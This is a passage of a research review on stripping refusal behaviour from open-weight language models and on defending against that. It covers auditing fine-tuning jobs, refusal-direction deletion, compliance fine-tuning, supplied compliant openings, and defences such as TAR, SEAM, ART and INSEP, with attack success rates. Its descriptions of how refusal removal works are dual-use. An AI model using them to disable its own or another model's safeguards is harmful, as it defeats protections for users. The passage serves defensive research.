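|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Standard test with harmful requests | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Training data | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Training data and questions | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| The same, plus the standard test | 35.6 | 58.8 |
| The same, but with a test adapted to the training data | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| All tools, including data summaries and running code | 56.2 | 60.1 |

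The training data was the single most useful source, mainly because the agent could learn from it how to question the model. For instance, after reading examples in a cipher, the agent could write a harmful request in the same cipher and decode the answer. Summaries of the whole dataset helped it find the attack that hid a few harmful examples among many harmless ones.

The 56.2% figure is imprecise because it depends on only 100 audits of harmless models. A 1% limit therefore allows one false alarm, and a slightly different score on one or two audits can change the cut-off substantially. When the agent had every tool except the ability to run code, it detected 4.2% of attacks at the 1% limit and 59.5% at the 5% limit. Combining several audits made the results steadier. With access only to the data and both models, a single agent caught 5.6% of attacks without any false alarms, while an agent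 that reviewed ten such audits caught 49.4%.

Some of the false alarms were partly justified. One model fine-tuned on harmless Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. Other researchers found the same weakening of refusal after harmless training. A provider has to decide whether to block such a model, whatever the customer intended.

Even a 1% false alarm rate matters, because most customers are honest. If one job in 1,000 were an attack, then out of 100,000 jobs the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless jobs. Only about one flag in 19 would be correct.

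A provider can also compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs the same prompts through both versions and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set, to separate changes in meaning from changes in style. The model's score is the size of the change that remains after the style changes are removed. The method requires neither harmful examples nor generated text.

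The score separated contaminated models from clean ones perfectly (an AUROC of 1.0) when 1% of the training data was harmful medical advice. Harmful replies did not appear until contamination reached 7.5%, even with a technique that exaggerates what a model has learned. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random text produced no signal, so the method did not respond to every change.

These results are promising for compliance training, which the methods for open-weight models detect less reliably. But Parekh ran the main tests on a model with half a billion parameters. At 5% contamination, the method reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 on three of four small models from different developers. The main tests also used prompts from the same medical field as the harmful data, and a provider would not know in advance which field to test. And bad medical advice differs from compliance with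 openly harmful requests.

All eight attacks in Egler and colleagues' study used supervised fine-tuning. Some providers also offer reward training, in which the training data may contain requests and a scoring rule but no example answers. An auditor would then have to infer from the rule what kind of answer it rewards. The auditor may also have very little data to examine, since Russinovich and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals by training it on one fairly mild request.

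## What the difference shows about safety training

The differences that help an auditor tell whether an attacker removed refusal or trained in compliance are also evidence about what safety training does to a model. The two attacks leave different models, so they do not undo the same thing in the same way. Researchers have proposed several accounts of safety training that might explain why. The table lists four of them, with the results we would expect if each were true.

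| Account of safety training | Expected result of refusal removal | Expected result of compliance training |
|---|---|---|
| It adds a small gate over intact abilities | Refusals disappear with few side effects | A tendency to comply outweighs the gate, and the rest of the model need not change |
| It acts mainly on the first words of an answer | Works only by changing the opening, so supplying a compliant opening should work as well | Mostly changes which opening words the model prefers |
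| It reroutes harmful requests away from the ordinary way of answering | Harmful requests return to the ordinary route, if the deleted direction was what diverted them | A small change in the weights undoes the diversion |
| It spreads refusal over several directions or components | Some refusal remains, and removing more of it costs more ability | Succeeds where deletion fails, because training can change every part at once |

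The accounts overlap. Rerouting would be one way to build a gate, for example, and a gate could act mainly on the first words.

### A gate over intact abilities

The best evidence for a gate is that removing refusal barely affects a model's other abilities. When Kabir and Tiganj deleted one direction from their models, the models scored near the maximum on the harmfulness test, yet most of their benchmark scores changed by less than 2 points. Young also cites Wei and colleagues (2024), who found that the weights critical to safety make up about 3% of a model's parameters and are separate from those that matter for useful tasks.

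But removing the gate had side effects, which we would not expect if the gate only produced refusals. Truthfulness scores fell in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited, and Fafuła's edited models became more optimistic about share prices. Either the deleted direction controls more than refusal, such as a general tendency to resist what the user wants, or the edit is too coarse to remove only the gate.

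It is also doubtful that safety training "adds" the gate. Joad and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues (2024) showing that models without safety training already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests, and that refusal directions from safety-trained models carry over to them. Safety training may therefore strengthen a tendency to refuse that the model had already learned in pretraining. In that case, an attacker who deletes the direction also removes refusal behavior that the developer did not add.

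The effect of supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers is harder to explain with a gate. When Kabir and Tiganj put the original refusal signal back into their fine-tuned models, refusals did not return. If training had only outweighed the gate, restoring the signal should have given the gate back some influence.

### The first words of an answer

A reply usually continues as it opens, with a refusal after an apology or an answer after "Here are". Training that changed only the openings would therefore be enough to pass most safety tests. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training concentrates on the first few tokens.

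*HARC* provides some evidence about what happens after those tokens. It measured the harm and refusal signals just before the model began its reply and while it was writing. With two kinds of jailbreak prompt, at least one of the signals was weak before the reply. Both became strong once the model was producing harmful text, but the model continued anyway. *HARC*'s explanation is that the refusal signal came too late, after the model had committed to an answer.

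However, writing a compliant opening for the model achieves far less than removing refusal, so the opening can't be all that matters. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compared the two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, using AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Supplying an opening raised attack success from 5% to 10%, while refusal removal raised it to 97%. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of defences against refusal removal, found a similar gap on Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale of harm from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.10 with a supplied opening and 0.80 after refusal removal.

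The comparison favours deletion somewhat, because Kuo and colleagues used one fixed opening but tried up to 96 edits on each request. The developers may also have trained these models to recover from compliant openings. Model size matters too. On BeaverTails, another set of requests, the supplied opening raised success from 15% to 30% on a Llama model with one billion parameters and from 16% to 37% on one with three billion, but only from 13% to 20% on one with eight billion.

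Even so, the gap is too large for a strict version of this account to explain. Supplying the opening of a reply gets the model past its first words but leaves the refusal signal in place for the rest, whereas deleting the signal removes it at every token. The signal in these models seems able to stop an answer that has already begun.

### Rerouting harmful requests

Two studies from 2024, both summarised by Young, examined how training changes a model internally. Jain and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning minimally changes the part of each layer that processes one token's vector at a time. The change moves unsafe requests towards the null space of the layer's weights, which is the set of vectors that the weights multiply to zero, so a request that lands there doesn't trigger the layer's usual processing. Andrew Lee and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation taught the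 model to bypass its capacity to produce toxic text.

On this account, an attack only has to make the model process harmful requests like ordinary ones again. Nanfack and colleagues did something close to this by mapping the activations of harmful requests onto those of harmless ones, and their models complied without being given any examples of harmful answers.

Kuo and colleagues saw a similar movement after plain refusal removal. They edited a one-billion-parameter Llama model and plotted its activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, before and after it had written part of a reply. The harmful requests that the model answered had moved towards the harmless ones, and it refused every harmful request that stayed apart. But it also refused several that had moved, so resembling a harmless request was not enough to get an answer.

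The main difficulty is telling rerouting from a gate, since rerouting and gating both leave the ability intact and either attack should recover it. In Cao and colleagues' models, harmful and harmless requests stayed apart at the end of the request and drew closer only just before the reply. Any diversion would therefore have to happen late, after the model has distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and if fine-tuning undoes the diversion, it does so at that stage. The evidence from Lee and colleagues is also indirect, because avoiding toxic language may not work the same way as refusing a request.

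### Refusal spread over several directions

If safety training spreads refusal across many directions, deleting any one of them should leave much of the refusal intact. Joad and colleagues tested this with the directions they had computed for 11 kinds of refusal. They pooled harmful requests that three models refused, deleted one direction at a time and counted how many refusals disappeared.

| Model | Best direction from a single kind of refusal | Direction from all 11 kinds together |
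|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.1% | 81.1% |

Most of the single-kind directions did much worse than the best one. On Gemma, five of the 11 removed fewer than 1% of refusals. These figures are hard to reconcile with another test in the same paper, in which deleting a general safety direction removed most safety-related refusals but left many refusals made for other reasons, such as missing information. The two tests used different pools of requests, which may explain part of the conflict.

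Backup mechanisms could have the same effect as several directions. Joad and colleagues cite a study by Prakash and colleagues (2026) that found refusal features that stay inactive until an edit suppresses earlier ones. In such a model, deleting the active signal would activate a second one.

The table's last column shows a problem for this account. Deleting the single direction computed from all 11 kinds removed most refusals in all three models. More safety training doesn't necessarily spread refusal across more dimensions, either. Young cites a study by Lan and colleagues (2026) in which adversarial safety training of a model with seven billion parameters moved refusal to an earlier layer but left it in just as few dimensions.

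### One direction or many

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones that suggest refusal involves up to five dimensions, but two later papers found that a single direction is enough to control it.

Joad and colleagues added their 11 directions to the residual stream one at a time. The directions had typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to right angles, yet they all had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. On Gemma, each raised refusal of harmful and harmless requests alike from 50% to at least 92%. Rates that high leave little room for differences, but weaker additions also produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The directions did change how the model refused. One made it stress that it was not human, another made it say tersely that it did not understand, and others led to moral judgements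 or warnings about the law.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if control over it improves as the number of directions rises to t and then levels off. Control means that adding the directions causes the behaviour and deleting them suppresses it, and incoherent replies count as failures. By this definition, refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional in both models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Several different directions worked about equally well on their own.

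Wang and colleagues also tested refusals unrelated to harm by telling the models to turn down every request and then asking harmless questions. Even deleting five directions did not reliably control these refusals. The deletion had little effect on Llama and damaged Qwen's text. Directions computed from harmful requests also did little to suppress these refusals. Refusal removal therefore deletes something specific to refusals triggered by harmful content, and the model keeps its general ability to decline. The study used only 50 requests in each test, and larger models may differ.

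Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Wollschläger and colleagues asked how many directions can influence refusal, and Wang and colleagues asked how many are needed to control it. Many directions could each be sufficient if they all share a component.

This could also explain why addition and deletion gave Joad and colleagues such different results. If 11 directions of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.5 between every pair, each has a similarity of √(6/11), or about 0.74, to the direction of their average, which is the common direction. Adding any one of them moves the model about 0.74 times as far along the common direction as adding the same amount of the common direction itself. A slightly larger dose makes up the difference, so all 11 have similar effects. Deleting one of them removes only part of the common direction and leaves √(1 − 6/11), or about 0.67,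 of its length, while deleting the average direction removes all of it. The real similarities are less regular, but the table shows the same pattern.

A common component can't explain all of Wollschläger and colleagues' findings. On a small Gemma model, they found that deleting several independent directions worked better than deleting the mean difference. Young cites a study of Llama-3-8B by Pan and colleagues (2025) which suggests that one dominant direction governs refusal, while smaller directions at right angles to it, such as one for role-play, adjust its effect.

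### Removing refusal from models hardened against fine-tuning

Defences are a more practical test of these accounts, because each changes one thing about how a model refuses. Kuo and colleagues tested two defences designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning by attacking the protected models with refusal removal.

TAR, one defence against fine-tuning attacks, repeatedly simulates such an attack during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the model still prefers refusals afterwards. Another defence, SEAM, arranges the weights so that a training step towards harmful answers also makes the model worse at answering ordinary requests. An attacker who fine-tunes a SEAM model to give harmful answers should therefore end up with a model that is no longer useful.

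Removing refusal takes no training steps, so it never triggers SEAM's defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised attack success on AdvBench from 0% to 96% with SEAM, from 4% to 62% with TAR, and from 5% to 97% with neither defence.

These figures generously count a request as answered if any of 96 edits produced a harmful reply. A randomly chosen edit worked on only 4% of AdvBench requests with SEAM, but if the 96 edits succeeded independently at that rate, at least one would work on 1 − 0.96⁹⁶, or 98%, of the requests. Luck does not explain the AdvBench result, however, because the single edit that did best on a separate set of requests worked on 84% of the AdvBench requests. On HarmBench, the best single edit for SEAM worked on only 8% of requests, although at least one of five chosen edits worked on 90%.

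The results for TAR are less certain, because two tables in the paper report different figures for the same attack. One gives 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, and the other gives 68% and 77%. The 33% is harder to believe, since the paper also reports 40% for a single edit on HarmBench, and trying more edits can't lower a score that counts success with any of them.

TAR's greater resistance may also come partly from damage to the model's general ability. The model protected with TAR scored 47.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 68.0% for the original model and 63.0% for the one protected with SEAM. A model that has lost that much ability will give fewer answers that a judge would call harmful.

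The attack's success against SEAM fits the gate account well. SEAM made the model hard to retrain but left its refusals dependent on a direction that an attacker could find and delete. Kuo and colleagues conclude more broadly that harmful fine-tuning often works by removing refusals rather than teaching the model anything new, so a defence that blocks only the teaching does not prevent the easier attack.

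### Defences aimed at refusal removal

Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that refusal is easy to remove because models express it in short, formulaic sentences, which concentrate the refusal signal. They trained three small models to refuse at length, giving a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. After refusal removal, these models still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests, compared with 14% to 21% for the ordinary versions.

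This looks like strong support for the idea that refusal can be spread out, but the measure may overstate how well the defence works. The judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, so a model that had stopped refusing and wrote only the neutral overview could still count as refusing. Removal also did more damage than usual. The smallest model's MMLU score fell from 59.6 to 54.4, and only 89.1% of the Llama model's replies remained coherent. This damage is to be expected if refusal is spread out, since the deleted direction now overlaps with other abilities.

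Abu Shairah and colleagues explain the protection by the distance between the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests. Removing refusal reduced this distance less in the models with extended refusals. Their figures for Llama don't support the explanation. After removal, the distance was 61.0 in the protected model, which still refused, and 83.3 in the ordinary model, which mostly complied.

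A different approach hides the signal instead of spreading it. Truong's *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases* replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes and adjusts the later weights that read them, so that the model behaves as before but the refusal direction is harder for an attacker to extract. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusal after the attack was only 2.16 points higher than without the defence. On Gemma-2-9B, the method reduced the loss of refusal by 14.70 points, but it also reduced usefulness more than on Llama.

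Developers can also train a model to refuse while its refusal direction is deleted. Young cites a study by Yu and colleagues (2025) in which this training cut the success rate of deletion on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. Kuo and colleagues' version, ART, deletes the direction at the layer where doing so causes the most harm, and penalises the edited model for producing harmful text. On a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART lowered the success rate of refusal removal from 93% to 49%, but the model also began to refuse 11% of harmless requests.

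*INSEP*'s own defence goes after the estimate that the attack depends on. It trains the model to reduce

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the mean positions of harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. In the earlier toy example the means were 6.4 and 1.4. With variances of 1, d is 25/2 = 12.5. If training moved the harmful mean to 2.4, d would fall to 0.5, and an attacker's estimate of the direction would consist largely of noise. Further terms in the training keep the model's refusals and its ordinary answers as they were.

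Brugere and colleagues retrained several of these defences on the same models and attacked them all in the same ways. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Harm is scored from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the share of coherent replies.

| Defence | Harm after deleting the mean difference | Harm after an automated search for an edit | Harm with a supplied opening | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
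| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 99% |
| Yu and colleagues' training | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 99% |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 98% |
| Refusal aliases | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 54% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 100% |

The training that had worked well on Llama-3-8B hardly helped here, and refusal aliases reached low harm only by breaking the model. Other defences had the same problem elsewhere. One scored 0.003 for harm on a small Llama model but refused 86% of harmless requests.

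The column for supplied openings is the most informative about how refusal works. Both ART and the training by Yu and colleagues made the model more vulnerable to a compliant opening than it was with no defence. Teaching a model to refuse when one direction is missing seems not to have helped it refuse once it has started answering, and may have made it worse at doing so. This may depend on the model, since Kuo and colleagues found that ART lowered the success rate of supplied openings on Gemma from 20% to 5%.

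INSEP's results suggest that a model can refuse reliably even when harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction that deletion targets. If so, refusal does not require the single direction that ordinary safety training produces. But Brugere and colleagues designed both the defence and the overall score on which it came first. Most of the attackers' requests also overlapped with those used in INSEP's training, and the study did not include an attacker who searches the protected model for a better direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues do. A scanner that looks for separation between harmful and harmless requests might also wrongly flag a model trained with INSEP as having no safety training.

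### When a defence stops only one attack

Kuo and colleagues are the only researchers in this report who measured both attacks on the same protected models. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on BeaverTails requests for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defence | Fine-tuning on harmful answers | Refusal removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

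The two columns are not comparable, because refusal removal had many attempts at each request and the fine-tuning attack followed a single recipe. The results also depend on the judge. In the paper's main experiment, which used a different judge, refusal removal succeeded against TAR on only 26% of BeaverTails requests.

The results within each column, though, show that ART cut the success of refusal removal by a third and made no difference to fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the two attacks depend on different weaknesses. Under ART, the model learned to refuse without the deleted direction. Fine-tuning can succeed without deleting a direction, by building a tendency to comply that outweighs refusal, whatever produces the refusal.

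If a defence stops only refusal removal, then refusal no longer depends on something the attacker can estimate from averages, but the model may be just as capable of harm and just as easy to retrain. A defence that stops only compliance training makes the weights resist a certain kind of learning, but may leave the original refusal mechanism as exposed as before. In both cases, someone who holds the weights can choose the attack, so the model is only as well protected as it is against the more effective one. Combining defences helped, but refusal removal still succeeded on two thirds of requests against the best combination in the table.

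*HARC*'s method of linking the harm and refusal signals is another example of protection against jailbreaks that did not carry over to fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43.0% to 9.2%. *HARC* excluded weight changes from its threat model but did test fine-tuning on harmful examples. The protection collapsed about as quickly as that of a model with ordinary refusal training. Circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal representations of harmful content more broadly, lasted about two and a half times as long.

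*HARC*'s explanation is that its change is confined to two directions, which spares the model's other abilities but leaves an attacker little to undo. If that is right, there is a trade-off between preserving the model's abilities and making a defence hard to reverse. INSEP also makes a low-rank change, so it might be equally easy to train away, but Brugere and colleagues did not test that.

Nobody seems to have tried refusal removal on a HARC model, and the attack could plausibly fail or succeed. Because the harm and refusal signals are tied together, recognising harm might restore the refusal that deletion suppressed. But the training also makes the harm and refusal directions more alike in the layers it targets, so deleting one would remove more of the other. The attack might then work as well as before and also damage harm recognition.

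### Teaching refusal and withholding knowledge

All the defences so far leave dangerous knowledge in the model and are meant to control access to it. A developer can instead keep that knowledge out of the pretraining text. Either attack would be no less likely to stop the refusals, but the resulting answers would be worse.

Neither refusal removal nor reward training can give a model knowledge it never learned. Supervised fine-tuning could, but the attacker would have to provide that knowledge, and someone who can write out correct answers has less need of the model. If a model lacks the knowledge, the difficulty of an attack therefore depends on how hard the knowledge is to get rather than how hard the refusals are to remove.

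Safety-focused pretraining combines the two approaches. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested a series of 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in how their developers had treated unsafe text. The developers left this text out for some models and, for others, added rewritten versions that explained the danger, labels that marked harmful passages, or examples of refusals. The researchers gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, before and after deleting a direction while the model ran.

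The version that combined every measure lost the fewest refusals after the edit. The version with only filtering and rewritten text refused harmful requests most often before the edit, but the edit removed many of those refusals. Filtering alone did not protect refusals either. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that varied safety training spreads the signal through the model, which would support the spread account.

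Their attack may have been too weak to show this. As they describe it, they centred the activations of harmful and harmless requests separately before looking for the main direction of variation. This removes the difference between the two groups' means, which is what other versions of the attack delete. The edit still reduced refusals in several models, so the direction had some connection with refusal. But it had no effect on a Qwen3 model, although Hadetskyi and colleagues removed many refusals from one member of that family with the standard method. A model that kept refusing after the weaker edit might therefore stop after the standard one.

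The study also counted refusals without checking the answers, so it can't show whether filtering reduced the harmful information the models could give. A filtered model that answers every harmful request may be safer than an unfiltered one that refuses most of them until someone edits it, even though the refusal rates would suggest the opposite. A proper test would remove refusals from both models and compare the accuracy of their answers.

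Withholding knowledge from a model also has limits. Much of the knowledge a dangerous task requires also appears in ordinary chemistry, biology or programming, so a capable model may work out part of what its developer left out. A user can also paste a missing document into the prompt. And many harmful requests, such as those for harassment or a fraudulent email, require only ordinary writing ability, which no developer would want to leave out.
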